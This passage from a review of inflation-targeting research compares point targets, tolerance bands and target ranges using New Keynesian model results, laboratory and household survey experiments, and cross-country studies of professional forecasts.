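With α at 0.5, inflation could be 0.8 points above target today, then 0.4, then 0.2, and so on. It could also start at 0.3 or −0.6. Each path is consistent with the bank's rule and with what people expect, so inflation can jump from one to another merely because the public mood changes. Economists call this a sunspot equilibrium, after the idea that an irrelevant event can move the economy if everyone expects it to. With α at 1.5, inflation that started at 0.8 would rise to 1.2, 1.8, 2.7 and keep rising. If people rule out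 runaway inflation, they can only expect inflation to be on target.

The path that begins at 0.8 never leaves the range, so the bank never gets to carry out its threat. In the full model, the exact condition for ruling out sunspots near the target is

α₀ + (1 − β)φ/κ > 1

where β is the weight people put on next quarter relative to this one, φ is the bank's response to output, and κ measures how strongly output affects inflation. Because β is very close to 1, α₀ has to be above 1 or only just below it. Other economists have shown that when policy switches between tough and soft periods at random, the tough periods can make up for the soft ones. They cannot do so here, because the target itself lies in the soft region and an economy close to it stays there.

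The danger is smaller when the range is narrower, because sunspot movements inside a very narrow range are very small. Le Bihan and colleagues accept that a central bank might tolerate some of them. The danger also depends on expected inflation feeding back into actual inflation. Outsiders' doubts about an AI developer's safety threshold have no comparable effect on what its models can do.

*The Eurozone as an Inflation Target Zone* (2022) seems at first to contradict this result, because it allows the central bank not to intervene inside the range. But it does so only if people expect inflation to fluctuate around the central value, and in the New Keynesian model inaction makes that expectation unreliable.

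### The cost of a milder response

A central bank can satisfy the Taylor principle both inside and outside the range and still respond less strongly inside it. To measure the effect, Le Bihan and colleagues fitted a richer version of their model to euro-area data from 1997 to 2014 and simulated a million quarters. With a range of 1 point either side of the target, cutting the response inside the range (α₀) from 1.5 to 1.4 made inflation more variable unless the bank also raised the response outside it (α₁) from 1.5 to about 1.75. Each reduction inside the range required an increase about two and a half times as large outside it, and interest rates became more volatile. When the range was 2 points either side, almost no increase outside could compensate.

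Le Bihan and colleagues give two reasons for these unfavourable terms. The more convincing one is that when a shock pushes inflation out of the range, people know that policy will soften again once inflation returns. That prospect keeps their inflation expectations higher today, so the bank has to raise interest rates further than it would if it always responded strongly. The other reason is that inflation is not often outside the range, so the stronger response has few chances to work. This cannot explain much, because inflation in their simulations was inside the range only about 45% of the time.

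These results assume that people know the target and understand the bank's rule. Le Bihan and colleagues did not model any gain in credibility from a range, so they say their analysis is not a full assessment. Their model also gives no reason for long-run forecasts to settle away from the target if the bank obeys the Taylor principle. Lasting drift would require the public to be unsure what the bank is aiming at.

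### When the aim itself moves

*Point versus Band Targets for Inflation* (Beechey and Österholm, 2018) uses a model to compare a fixed point target of 2% with a "band target" of 1 to 3%. Under the band target, the central bank can aim for any rate within the range, changes its aim over time, and does not tell the public what it is. Under both targets, people forecast inflation purely from past inflation, giving more weight to recent figures.

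The central bank in the model tends to raise the inflation rate it aims for when a shock pushes inflation up. It then doesn't have to reduce output as much, but inflation stays high for longer and people learn to expect higher inflation. These results are for the case where people learn at a moderate speed. The loss is a weighted average of the variances of inflation and output.

| Outcome | Point target of 2% | Range of 1 to 3% |
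|---|---|---|
| Variance of inflation | 1.16 | 1.48 |
| Variance of output | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Variance of expected inflation | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Loss with 10% of the weight on inflation | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Loss with 50% of the weight on inflation | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Loss with 90% of the weight on inflation | 1.09 | 1.37 |

The range does better only if the bank cares far more about stable output than about stable inflation. Based on the variances in the table, the two formats perform equally well when the bank gives inflation about 15% of the weight. That weight varies from about 12% to 21% across the learning speeds that Beechey and Österholm tried. They consider such unequal preferences unlikely in practice.

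Expectations vary more in the simulation because the bank uses the freedom that the range allows, not because the public reacts to the announcement of a range. If the bank always aimed at 2%, the two columns would be identical. The economist Lars Svensson, quoted by Beechey and Österholm, thinks that central banks with ranges do seem to aim for the middle. If he is right, the model overstates the harm. It may understate the harm if people hear about the range and conclude that the bank will let inflation vary more.

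Bounds can also steady expectations if people believe in them. In *Inflation Targeting and Target Instability*, the perceived target drifts only within limits. Milani points out that such limits can have this effect because people who think the target is near the upper edge know it has little room to rise further. Economists call this a honeymoon effect, a term they first used for exchange-rate bands.

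### How four central banks responded

Milani tested whether central banks respond less when inflation is inside their ranges by estimating a New Keynesian model for Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Sweden, using data on output, inflation, interest rates and survey forecasts. The model allowed the strength of each bank's response to differ inside and outside its range. People in the model had to learn the bank's rule from experience, and waves of optimism or pessimism could also shift their forecasts.

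All four banks satisfied the Taylor principle inside their bands, so none treated its band as a zone of inaction. They often responded more strongly to current inflation inside the band than outside it. This is puzzling, but Milani suggests that inflation may have left the bands because of shocks that the banks expected to pass. When he modeled the banks as responding to expected inflation instead, the difference largely disappeared.

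Milani also compared a model in which the public learns a single pattern for the economy with one in which it learns separate patterns for inflation inside and outside the band. The single-pattern model fitted the data better in all four countries, as one would expect if the central banks behaved much the same way inside and outside the band, since the public would then have had little difference to learn.

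For these four countries, the estimates are evidence against the flexibility hypothesis's premise that a range loosens policy. They do not show that a pure range is harmless, because Milani treats target ranges and tolerance bands as the same, and most of his cases had a point or a midpoint for at least part of the time. All four central banks had also targeted inflation for a long time, and a weaker bank might behave differently.

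### How often inflation lands inside

The credibility-enhancement hypothesis starts from the fact that a central bank cannot hit an inflation target of 2.0% exactly. *Communicating Monetary Policy Rules* points out that in standard models inflation approaches its target only gradually after a shock, so the bank misses an exact target almost all the time. A band, together with a period within which inflation should return to it, gives outsiders a test that the bank can pass.

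Andersson and Jonung (2017), in *How Tolerant Should Inflation-Targeting Central Banks Be?*, add that inflation is hard to measure. In Sweden in 2015, it was zero by the main consumer price index, 0.9% by a version that excludes the effect of mortgage rates, and 1.9% by the broadest price index for national output. Sampling error alone makes the consumer price figure uncertain by about 0.3 percentage points either way. They therefore favour an explicit band, which lets the central bank be candid about what it can control.

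The wider a band is relative to the typical miss, the more often inflation lands inside it. Suppose misses follow a normal distribution centred on the target, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Inflation is then within 0.5 points of the target about 38% of the time, within 1 point about 68% of the time, and within 1.5 points about 87% of the time. If each year's miss is independent of the last, the chance of staying inside the band for five years in a row is under 1% for the narrowest band, 15% for the middle one and 49% for the widest. Real misses tend to persist, which makes long runs inside or outside the band more likely.

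Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, had a band of 1 percentage point either side of 2%, and inflation was outside it about half the time. On the same assumptions, this implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Andersson and Jonung have recommended a band of 2 points either side, which would contain inflation about 82% of the time with that standard deviation.

A higher success rate could sustain itself. *Inflation Targeting* (Demertzis and Viegi, 2009) describes how a bank that keeps inflation within its band gains credibility, which makes it easier to succeed again, even after large and lasting shocks. Suppose the public loses trust in a bank and expects 3% inflation instead of 2%. If half of that increase feeds into actual inflation, inflation will centre on 2.5%, and the success rate for a band of 1 to 3% will fall from 68% to 62%.

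The target also has to work as a focal point, a number that people settle on because they expect others to settle on it too. Demertzis and Viegi conclude that the best width lies between a very narrow band, which provides a clear focal point but is hard to hit, and a very wide one, which is easy to hit but may leave people with no clear number. *Inflation Targets as Focal Points* (2008) adds that a numerical target anchors expectations better only if people do not expect large shocks and if other public information is unclear. In *Inflation targets as focal points*, Demertzis and Viegi (2020) discuss a band of 0 to 4% for the European Central Bank and admit that it looks rather wide given the euro area's inflation record.

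### What people learn from a hit or a miss

A wider band makes each success less informative. Suppose people think a central bank is equally likely to be still aiming at 2% or to have moved to 3% without saying so. They judge it only by whether inflation falls within the announced band around 2%, and inflation's deviations from the bank's actual aim have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point in either case. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives their belief after one year.

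| Band around 2% | Chance of a hit if the bank aims at 2% | Chance of a hit if it aims at 3% | Belief that it aims at 2% after a hit | Belief after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 38% | 24% | 61% | 45% |
| ±1 | 68% | 48% | 59% | 38% |
| ±1.5 | 87% | 69% | 56% | 30% |
| ±2 | 95% | 84% | 53% | 22% |

With the narrowest band, a miss barely changes what people believe, because even an honest bank misses most of the time. With the widest band, a miss cuts their confidence by more than half. This supports a warning by Ben Bernanke and colleagues, cited by Beechey and Österholm, that missing a range could damage credibility more than missing a point. The results also support the idea of an intermediate width. On average across hits and misses, a bank that really aims at 2% raises the public's confidence to 51.2% with the narrowest band, 52.4% with a band of ±1.5, and 51.8% with the widest.

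These gains exist only because people in the example ignore how far inflation missed. A person who sees inflation of 3.2% and compares it with 2% will draw the same conclusion whatever band the bank has published. The credibility-enhancement hypothesis therefore holds only if people judge the bank by whether inflation stays inside the band, or learn from the band how large ordinary misses are. Newspapers and parliaments may well judge the bank in the first way, and the Bank of England's duty to write an open letter encourages this.

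In 2010 Sweden's Riksbank called the band around its 2% inflation target obsolete, arguing that frequent misses had no tangible effect on long-term inflation expectations because people already trusted the target. The Riksbank was judging its own record, but if it was right, a bank that has already earned trust gains little from keeping inflation within its band more often. Andersson and Jonung are more critical of the decision, since dropping the band also let the Riksbank stray further from 2% without clearly breaking its commitment.

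### What each hypothesis predicts

The two hypotheses lead to different expectations about survey forecasts and interest rates.

| Observation | Flexibility hypothesis | Credibility-enhancement hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates while inflation is inside the range | The bank responds less than it does outside | The bank can respond just as strongly |
| Long-run forecasts | They spread out or drift within the range | They stay near the reference value, if the bank has given one |
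| Forecasts after a small miss | They move more under a range than under a point | They move less, because people regard the miss as normal |
| Forecasts after inflation crosses the edge | They turn back towards the range, because people expect a stronger response | They move further away, because people lose trust |

The hypotheses differ most in the last row, but inflation crosses the edge of a range often enough for a clean test in only a few countries, and a shock large enough to push it across may change forecasts for other reasons. Pass-through is easier to measure. Low pass-through under ranges would favour the credibility-enhancement hypothesis only if forecasts also stayed close to the intended value.

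Under the flexibility hypothesis, any harm should also be greater from a pure range, which names no point, than from a tolerance band. A bank can publish a band without loosening policy if it keeps aiming at its point and responds to inflation as strongly as before. A high hit rate by itself supports neither hypothesis, because widening a band raises the hit rate even if expectations don't change.

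## Laboratory and survey experiments on points, bands and ranges

Central banks rarely change only the format of a target, but researchers can change the wording alone in an experiment, so any difference in forecasts comes from the wording or from chance. In laboratory experiments, small groups of students repeatedly forecast inflation in a simulated economy that their forecasts help to drive. In survey experiments, thousands of households read a sentence or two about a target and then state what inflation they expect.

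### A range with and without its midpoint

Cornand and M'baye's *Band or Point Inflation Targeting?* (2016, published as a journal article in 2018) reports a learning-to-forecast experiment. Six students predict next period's inflation, 60 times in a row. Each time, a computer puts their average prediction into a New Keynesian model, calculates inflation, output and the interest rate, and shows them the result. The students' pay depends on their accuracy. A perfect forecast earns 120 points, a miss of one percentage point earns 40, and a miss of three percentage points or more earns nothing.

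With the numbers that Cornand and M'baye chose, the model boils down to

π = 0.385 + 0.915·πᵉ + 0.154·y₋₁ + shock

where πᵉ is the students' average forecast and y₋₁ is last period's output relative to normal. If output is normal and the students expect 4%, inflation comes out at about 4.05% before the shock. If they expect 5%, it comes out at 4.96%. Forecasts nearly fulfil themselves, so a number that the students settle on together can hold inflation close to it.

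The simulated central bank always aimed at 5% inflation and followed the same interest-rate rule. Half the groups read that the target was 4 to 6%, and the other half that it was 5%, plus or minus 1 percentage point. No group saw 5% without a range, so the experiment measures the effect of naming the range's midpoint. It does not test the flexibility hypothesis, that a bank with a range responds less when inflation is inside it, because the bank followed the same rule under both announcements. Cornand and M'baye also varied the shocks, giving them a variance of 0.08 in half the sessions and 0.5 in the rest. Four groups played each combination of target wording and shock variance.

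| Outcome | Range of 4–6% | 5%, plus or minus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small shocks: average forecast (%) | 4.61 | 4.77 |
| Small shocks: average inflation (%) | 4.62 | 4.75 |
| Small shocks: lowest and highest group average (%) | 4.54, 4.72 | 4.37, 4.99 |
| Large shocks: average forecast (%) | 5.03 | 5.03 |
| Large shocks: average inflation (%) | 5.03 | 5.03 |
| Large shocks: lowest and highest group average (%) | 4.94, 5.15 | 4.91, 5.16 |

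Inflation started at zero, but from the fifth period on, its average across the groups stayed between 4 and 6% in every treatment. With small shocks, it converged on 5% faster when the students knew the midpoint. Cornand and M'baye describe this result as lower inflation under the range. Both averages were below the 5% target, so inflation under the range was further from it.

They also found that inflation was slightly less volatile under the range, while output and the interest rate were less volatile when the bank named the midpoint. The inflation result is significant only at the 10% level, and it conflicts with their simulations, in which inflation was steadier when forecasters used the point than when they ignored it.

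The evidence for faster convergence is also weaker than the published p-value suggests. Cornand and M'baye report 0.0001 for the difference in inflation. With four groups on each side, a rank test on group averages cannot give a two-sided p-value below about 0.03, so their test must have treated periods as independent observations, even though each period's inflation depends on the last. A rank test on the eight group averages gives about 0.34. One of the four groups that knew the midpoint averaged 4.37% inflation, further from the target than any group with the range.

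The formats performed equally well when shocks were large. Cornand and M'baye offer two explanations. The bank then has little control over inflation, so it matters less whether people know exactly what inflation rate it is aiming for. Students also tended to extrapolate recent trends, and large shocks created more trends for them to follow. The result fits the prediction in *Inflation Targets as Focal Points* that a numerical target helps only if people do not expect large shocks.

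Noise is another possible explanation. A typical large shock moved inflation by about 0.55 points in a single period, compared with 0.22 points for a typical small one, and a difference of 0.13 points between formats is hard to detect in that much noise. Cornand and M'baye suggest that naming a midpoint may be of little use in emerging economies, where large shocks are common, but four groups per treatment are too few to establish that.

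### A point with and without its band

A much larger experiment makes the opposite comparison, in which everyone learns the point and only some learn the band. In *The Effect of Inflation Uncertainty on Household Expectations and Spending*, Kostyshyna and Petersen (2024) surveyed 5,082 Canadian households in April and May 2020. Each respondent forecast inflation over the next 12 months, read either one randomly chosen statement about inflation or none, and then forecast it again. Six months later, about two thirds of them answered a follow-up survey that contained no new information.

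At the start, the respondents expected inflation of 7.9% on average, when it was 1.9%, and they thought the Bank of Canada was aiming for 6.7%. One group then read that the bank's inflation target was 2%, and another read that it was 2% "with a range between 1% and 3%". Other groups read about past inflation, the bank's forecast or the average forecast of professional economists. Both forecasts were shown either with or without a range.

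The table gives the change in each group's expectations compared with the group that read nothing, in percentage points.

| What respondents read | Immediately | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Past inflation of 1.9% | −0.24 | −0.18 |
| Target of 2% | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| Target of 2%, range of 1–3% | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Bank's forecast of about 2% | −0.47 | −0.56 |
| Bank's forecast, range of 1.4–2.6% | −0.57 | −0.24 |
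| Professional forecast of 1.7% | −0.73 | −0.65 |
| Professional forecast, range of 1.2–2.1% | −0.79 | +0.02 |

All the immediate effects are statistically significant, and Kostyshyna and Petersen round them to between 0.25 and 0.80 percentage points. These effects look small for people who expected inflation of almost 8%, partly because the method gives little weight to extreme answers, such as a forecast that falls from 40% to 2%. Kostyshyna and Petersen (2025) also give the plain averages in a later version of the paper. Expectations fell from 7.8 to 5.1% among people who read only the target and from 7.9 to 4.7% among those who also read the range, so both groups still expected more than twice the 2% target on average. Among those who read nothing, expectations fell from 7.8 to 7.1%.

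In a direct comparison of the two target groups, the band lowered expectations by a further 0.10 points, with a standard error of 0.06. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.22 points to an increase of 0.02. This is weak evidence that the band helped and fairly good evidence that it did no immediate harm.

The band also did not make people less likely to forecast exactly 2%. The share who did so rose from 10 to 23% in both groups. The share who forecast between 1 and 3% rose to 42% without the band and 44% with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The band did not make people less certain about inflation either.

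That last result may depend on how uncertain people were to begin with. When respondents assigned probabilities to different inflation rates, the middle half of a typical person's distribution was 6.6 percentage points wide. Someone that unsure would take a range of 1 to 3% as a sign that inflation is more predictable than they had thought. Kostyshyna and Petersen use this to explain why ranges reduced uncertainty most among people who had been very uncertain. A professional forecaster who already expects inflation between 1.5 and 2.5% could conclude from the same range that inflation is less predictable than they had thought.

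Six months later, neither version of the target had a detectable effect. Their estimated effects differed by 0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.26, so the band could have raised or lowered expectations by half a point without producing a detectable difference. The effect of forecasts lasted longer, but only among people who had read them without a range. Across all three kinds of information, people who had seen a range expected inflation 0.29 points higher than those who had seen a single number.

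Kostyshyna and Petersen think a single number is easier to remember. Consistent with this, younger and less educated respondents retained the single-number versions better. University graduates retained the versions with a range better, and six months later their expectations were 1.2 points lower if they had read one.

Laboratory evidence on forecasts also favours a single number. In *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, Rholes and Petersen (2020) used another learning-to-forecast experiment to compare point projections with projections that also showed a spread of likely outcomes. The point projections guided expectations better and left participants less uncertain and in closer agreement. One possible reason these results differ from the Canadian survey's immediate results is that the students' forecasts affected the experimental economy, so each student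 gained from knowing which number the others were likely to use. Households answering a survey have no such reason to coordinate. Both studies concern forecasts, though, and people may interpret a spread around a forecast differently from a band around a target.

### "Below, but close to, 2%" against a plain 2%

In July 2021 the European Central Bank replaced its aim of inflation below, but close to, 2% with a symmetric target of 2%. It added that after very low inflation, it might let inflation run moderately above the target for a while. In *Forceful or Persistent*, Hoffmann, Moench and colleagues (2024) used an October 2021 Bundesbank survey of about 5,000 respondents to test how German households reacted to each change.

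All respondents first read a short description of the old aim and the new target. They then imagined that the old aim was still in force and assigned probabilities to four outcomes for inflation in two to three years: at most 1%, 1 to 2%, 2 to 3%, and above 3%. Next, Hoffmann and colleagues randomly divided them into eight groups and asked the same question again. Some groups considered the new target, either with or without the clause about overshooting. Six of the groups also had to assume that inflation would average 1% or 3% over the coming year.

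The table shows the differences in average expected inflation between groups, in percentage points.

| Comparison | No assumption about inflation | Inflation at 1% | Inflation at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New target without the clause, compared with the old aim | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| New target with the clause, compared with the old aim | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| New target with the clause, compared with the new target without it | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

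None of the differences in the first row is statistically significant. The clause had its clearest effect when respondents assumed low inflation, which is the situation it describes. They then assigned more probability to inflation between 2 and 3%, but did not expect it to go much higher. When they assumed inflation of 3%, they did not expect the bank to push it below 2% later. Households that read the clause therefore seem to have understood that it works in only one direction.

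These effects are small, partly because about 40% of respondents did not change their answers. Among those who did, the clause raised expected inflation by 0.23 points in the low-inflation scenario. The effect was 0.20 points among people with medium trust in the ECB, close to zero among those with low trust, and small and insignificant among those with high trust.

The first row is weaker evidence about formats than it seems. The old formula gave no exact number, but a reasonable reader would have put it at perhaps 1.8 or 1.9%, so even people whose forecasts matched each target exactly would have changed them by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. Respondents had also already read about the new target when they were asked to answer as if the old one still applied. And because the highest interval was open-ended, someone who expected 8% under one target and 4% under the other would have given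 the same answer both times.

Unlike the rest of the announcement, the clause describes what the bank would do in a particular situation. People reacted to it slightly more than to the change from a loose aim to an exact one. Nghiem's survey of 4,000 German households in early 2023, when inflation was high, also suggests that households need more than the number. Information about the ECB's target improved the anchoring of expectations when paired with a statement by the bank's president, although inflation projections worked best. The effects were again stronger among people who trusted the bank.

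### Which part of a range people respond to

Psychologists have also studied points and ranges in bargaining. The Program on Negotiation's *Anchoring Bias in Negotiation* gives the example of a seller whose car is worth $5,000 to $6,000 and who can open by asking for $7,000 or for "$6,500 to $7,500". The traditional advice is to avoid the range because the buyer will hear only $6,500. If people treated inflation ranges the same way, a worker who wanted a large pay rise would hear only the 3% in a range of 1 to 3%, and the employer would hear only the 1%.

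Ames and Mason (2015), in *Tandem Anchoring*, found that the traditional advice against offering a price range in negotiations is often wrong. In their studies, both ends of the range influenced buyers. They suggest this is because buyers use both ends to judge the lowest price the seller would accept, and because a very low counteroffer seems ruder in response to a range than to a single price.

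The effect of a range depends heavily on where it sits relative to the negotiator's target. In Ames and Mason's terms, a seller who has $7,000 in mind could ask for $7,000 to $7,500 (a bolstering range), $6,500 to $7,500 (a bracketing range) or $6,500 to $7,000 (a backdown range). According to Columbia Business School, where both of them teach, the first two can draw better counteroffers, while a backdown range is unwise. Asking for the top figure alone is not a good substitute, because the school also reports that far more negotiations collapsed after an aggressive single price. The Association for Psychological Science's *Offering a Range of Numbers Can Lead to an Edge in Negotiations* notes that very wide ranges lose some of their effect, and that the two ends of the most successful ranges were usually within 20% of each other.

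These findings apply only partly to inflation targets. A buyer wants a low price and knows that the seller wants a high one, whereas most households have no reason to prefer one end of a central bank's range when they forecast inflation. Wage negotiators do have such a reason, but Ames and Mason did not study them. Both sides also expect the seller's range to change because it is an opening bid, while a target range is supposed to stay in place.

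The "anchoring" in Ames and Mason's title is the anchoring bias, which *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes as a tendency to adjust too little from a value one has already considered. For example, people who have just considered whether a river is longer than 500 miles tend to give lower estimates of its length than people who have considered whether it is longer than 5,000 miles.

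Anchored expectations need not be biased. If the central bank reliably brings inflation back to its target, people are right to keep expecting the target. Suppose a household lowers its inflation estimate from 8% to 5% because it reads that the target is 2%. If it then raises the estimate to 7% as soon as petrol becomes more expensive, its expectations are still not anchored.

In the Canadian results, reading that inflation was 1.9% last year lowered expectations about as much as reading that the target was 2%, even though only the target is a commitment. The immediate effect of the target is therefore poor evidence that people believed the Bank of Canada would achieve it. They may have been learning what inflation normally is, or moving their answers towards a low number they had just seen. This second effect, anchoring, cannot be the whole explanation, because the professional forecast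 of 1.7% had about three times the effect of either statement.

### Reading a number once and watching a bank for years

Participants in these experiments have to look at the target, but many people in ordinary life never do, as Kumar and colleagues found among managers in New Zealand. Only 28% of the Canadians who read about the 2% target said they had already known it.

A survey also shows people a number once, without showing them what the bank does next. Credibility comes mostly from what people see the bank do over many years, including when inflation is far from the target. A household that reads "2%, with a range between 1% and 3%" cannot tell from this whether the bank will tolerate 2.9% for three years. The Canadian survey provides little evidence about pass-through, because its questions covered the next 12 months and it did not vary current inflation. The German survey varied current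 inflation, but only hypothetically.

The students in Cornand and M'baye's experiment watched a central bank for 60 periods, but the bank was a computer program that could only target 5% inflation. Average inflation also stayed inside the band after the first few periods. The credibility-enhancement hypothesis depends on how people react when a bank repeatedly hits or misses its range, and the students saw few serious misses.

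Duffy and Heinemann's experiment had a human central banker who could gain by breaking a promise, but it did not compare points with ranges. A direct test would add that comparison. Some central bankers would announce 2%, others 1 to 3%, and others 2% with a band, and all would face the same temptation to create surprise inflation. Researchers could then see whether the format changes how often the bankers keep their promises, and how quickly the other players stop believing those who break them.

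## Comparisons across countries with different inflation target formats

Professional forecasters, unlike the participants in those experiments, have watched real central banks hit and miss their targets for years. Economists can use their forecasts to compare countries whose inflation targets are points, ranges or bands. But each country chose its own format, perhaps for reasons that also affect what forecasters expect.

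*Definition of price stability, range and point inflation targets* (Castelnuovo, Rodriguez-Palenzuela and Nicoletti Altimari, 2003) is an early comparison based on surveys of long-term expectations in 15 industrial countries from 1990 to 2002. Expectations were generally well anchored except in Japan, and whether a country had announced a point or a range made no appreciable difference.

A sample of fifteen countries is small, and the period before 2003 offered little to compare. Ehrmann points out that central banks have since changed formats more often, and that many undershot their targets for years after the 2008 financial crisis. The failure to find a difference between formats in the earlier period is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

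Two studies from 2021 use the longer record and seem to contradict each other. Ehrmann, of the European Central Bank, finds that target ranges do best in several tests, while Grosse-Steffen, of the Banque de France, finds that they do worst.

### How strongly next year's forecasts follow inflation

Ehrmann studied ten advanced and ten emerging economies, starting three years before each adopted inflation targeting. The survey firm Consensus Economics asks professional forecasters each month what they expect inflation to be in the current and the next calendar year. Ehrmann used the July surveys, so the next-year forecast covers a period ending about 18 months later.

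His regression estimates how strongly the average forecast follows the latest inflation rate, which is called the pass-through. The pass-through can differ between formats, and between the years before and after a country adopted its target. He left out the first years of each target, until inflation had averaged within 1 percentage point of it for two years, because countries still bringing down high inflation would have distorted the comparison.

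Pass-through from inflation to forecasts for the next year was 0.449 under point targets, 0.406 under tolerance bands and 0.220 under target ranges. If inflation rose by 2 percentage points, forecasters would raise their forecasts by about 0.9 percentage points under a point target, 0.8 under a tolerance band and 0.4 under a target range. Steadier inflation does not seem to explain the difference. Ehrmann found no significant difference between formats in how often inflation was more than 1 percentage point from the target, or in how often it stayed there for up to a year.

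The figures for the full sample probably exaggerate the gap, however. If two countries have point targets of 2% and 6% and always hit them, forecasters in each may expect exactly the target and react to nothing. A line fitted to forecasts against inflation for both countries would still have a slope of 1, because the country with higher inflation also has higher forecasts. Mixing emerging economies, where targets tend to be higher, with advanced ones can have the same effect.

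This would explain why pass-through under points is higher in the full sample (0.449) than in either the advanced economies (0.317) or the emerging ones (0.286). Pass-through under ranges is lower in both groups, at 0.217 and 0.200 respectively, but the differences are only about 0.1 and neither is statistically significant. The evidence is stronger for current-year forecasts, where ranges have significantly lower pass-through than points in both groups.

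### When inflation strays from the target

Forecasters learn little about a central bank while inflation is on target, so Ehrmann separated out the periods in which inflation had been outside the announced interval for at least six of the previous twelve months. For point targets, which have no interval, he used 1 percentage point either side of the target. The table shows the pass-through from inflation to forecasts for the next year.

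| Economies and format | Inflation mostly close to target | Inflation often far from target |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced, point | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Advanced, tolerance band | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Advanced, range | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Emerging, point | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Emerging, tolerance band | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Emerging, range | 0.27 | 0.17 |

In advanced economies, pass-through under point targets rose by 65% after repeated misses, and Ehrmann concludes that such misses seriously damage a point target's credibility. In emerging economies, it fell by almost two thirds in the same circumstances, so point targets do not have this weakness everywhere.

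Ehrmann takes the results for advanced economies as support for the credibility-enhancement hypothesis, which is that a central bank with a target interval misses its target less often and so keeps people's trust. The results fit the flexibility hypothesis at least as well, because it implies that forecasts should follow inflation inside a range and stop following it outside. In advanced economies with target ranges, pass-through from inflation to forecasts was 0.33 inside the range and 0.15 outside. The difference is not statistically significant, so these figures are not enough to choose between the hypotheses.

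Ehrmann's second test measures disagreement as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of forecasts. In the full sample, forecasters disagreed least under tolerance bands. In emerging economies, they disagreed most under ranges, where the gap for next year's inflation was about 0.2 percentage points wider than under point targets and 0.3 percentage points wider than under bands. When inflation was often off target, the gap widened by a further 0.15 percentage points under ranges, compared with 0.07 under bands and 0.04 under point targets.

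Ehrmann infers that missing a range is particularly harmful to credibility in emerging economies, but the evidence is thin. Only three emerging economies in his list of targets ever had a range. Thailand accounts for 178 of the 286 months, the Philippines for 72 and Poland for 36, before he excludes the months in which inflation had not yet settled. He also does not mark the widening of disagreement under ranges as statistically significant, although disagreement outside a range was significantly greater than under a point target.

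### How close long-run forecasts lie to the target

Grosse-Steffen estimated what share of forecasters expect inflation to be at the target itself, using forecasts for two to six years ahead in 29 countries from 2005 to 2020. At those horizons, Consensus Economics publishes only the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the forecasts. So for each country and date, he fitted a smooth distribution, allowing it to be lopsided, to these four figures. He then calculated the share of the distribution within 0.1 percentage points of the target or the range's midpoint (between 1.9% and 2.1% for a 2% target).

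The window is narrow because long-run forecasts are so close together that an official band of 1 point either side would usually contain nearly all of them. Grosse-Steffen checked the method on forecasts for the next calendar year, for which every individual answer is available. The fitted share followed the true share closely, with an average correlation of 0.86, but was about 5 percentage points too low. Across all countries, the average share within the window was 15% for forecasts two years ahead and 27% for forecasts six years ahead.

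Grosse-Steffen then compared formats, controlling for the volatility of inflation, the quality of regulation, events common to all countries in a year, and permanent differences between countries. Six years ahead, the share near the target was 22 percentage points higher under a point than under a pure range, and 15 points higher under a hybrid. He reports these differences as increases of 90% and 60%, which correspond to a share of about 24% under a pure range.

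He concludes that points and hybrids do not differ significantly. His tests do find differences at the 5% level at two of the five horizons, but neither format has a clear lead, because hybrids did better three years ahead and points did better six years ahead.

The main result holds without the narrow window. When Grosse-Steffen instead measured how far the average forecast was from the target, forecasts six years ahead were about half a percentage point closer under point and hybrid targets than under ranges.

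A more serious problem is that a central bank with a pure range has not asked anyone to expect the midpoint. If its range is 1 to 3% and every forecaster expects 2.5%, they may believe the bank completely, yet none of their forecasts falls within the window around the midpoint. The result therefore shows that forecasters do not treat the midpoint of a range as an announced target, but not that they doubt the bank will keep inflation inside the range.

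### Forecasts after years of missed targets

Grosse-Steffen also measured what he calls risks to the inflation outlook, which are the shares of the distribution more than 0.1 points below or above the target. He describes them as tail risks, which suggests extreme forecasts, but with a 2% target, a forecast of 1.8% is in the lower tail.

Under hybrid targets, the share of six-year forecasts above the target was 33 percentage points lower than under range targets, and the share below it was 18 percentage points higher. Naming a number therefore seems to have shifted the whole distribution down as well as narrowed it. Point targets had smaller effects on both shares, and neither effect was statistically significant at that horizon.

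He then looked at countries that had missed their targets for a long time. His index averages the squared misses of the previous five years, counting shortfalls as negative, so a few large misses weigh more than many small ones. In countries with a target range, a one-standard-deviation worse record of low inflation raised the share of six-year forecasts below the target by 16 percentage points. The increase was about 9 points under a hybrid target, while for point targets the estimates imply no increase, and even a slight fall.

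Long periods of high inflation gave a similar but weaker pattern. The share of four-year-ahead forecasts above the target rose by 15 percentage points under a range and 2 percentage points under a hybrid, but fell under a point target. At six years ahead, neither the hybrid nor the point target differed significantly from a range. No format was significantly better at keeping forecasts inside the narrow window after persistent misses, so the benefit of a point target was mainly that forecasts did not skew towards the side of the misses.

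This can be reconciled with Ehrmann's finding that point targets in advanced economies did badly after repeated misses, because he studied forecasts for the next year. A forecaster can expect inflation to stay low for another year and still expect the central bank to return it to 2% within six years.

### Steady forecasts in the wrong place

Suppose one country has an inflation target range of 1 to 3% and another has a point target of 2%. For each extra point of inflation, the inflation forecast for next year rises by 0.2 points in the country with the range and 0.45 points in the country with the point target. Forecasts for six years ahead do not react to inflation in either country, but in the country with the range they have settled at 3%, a point above the midpoint.

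| Actual inflation (%) | Next year's forecast, range (%) | Next year's forecast, point (%) | Six-year forecast, range (%) | Six-year forecast, point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.55 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 2.45 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

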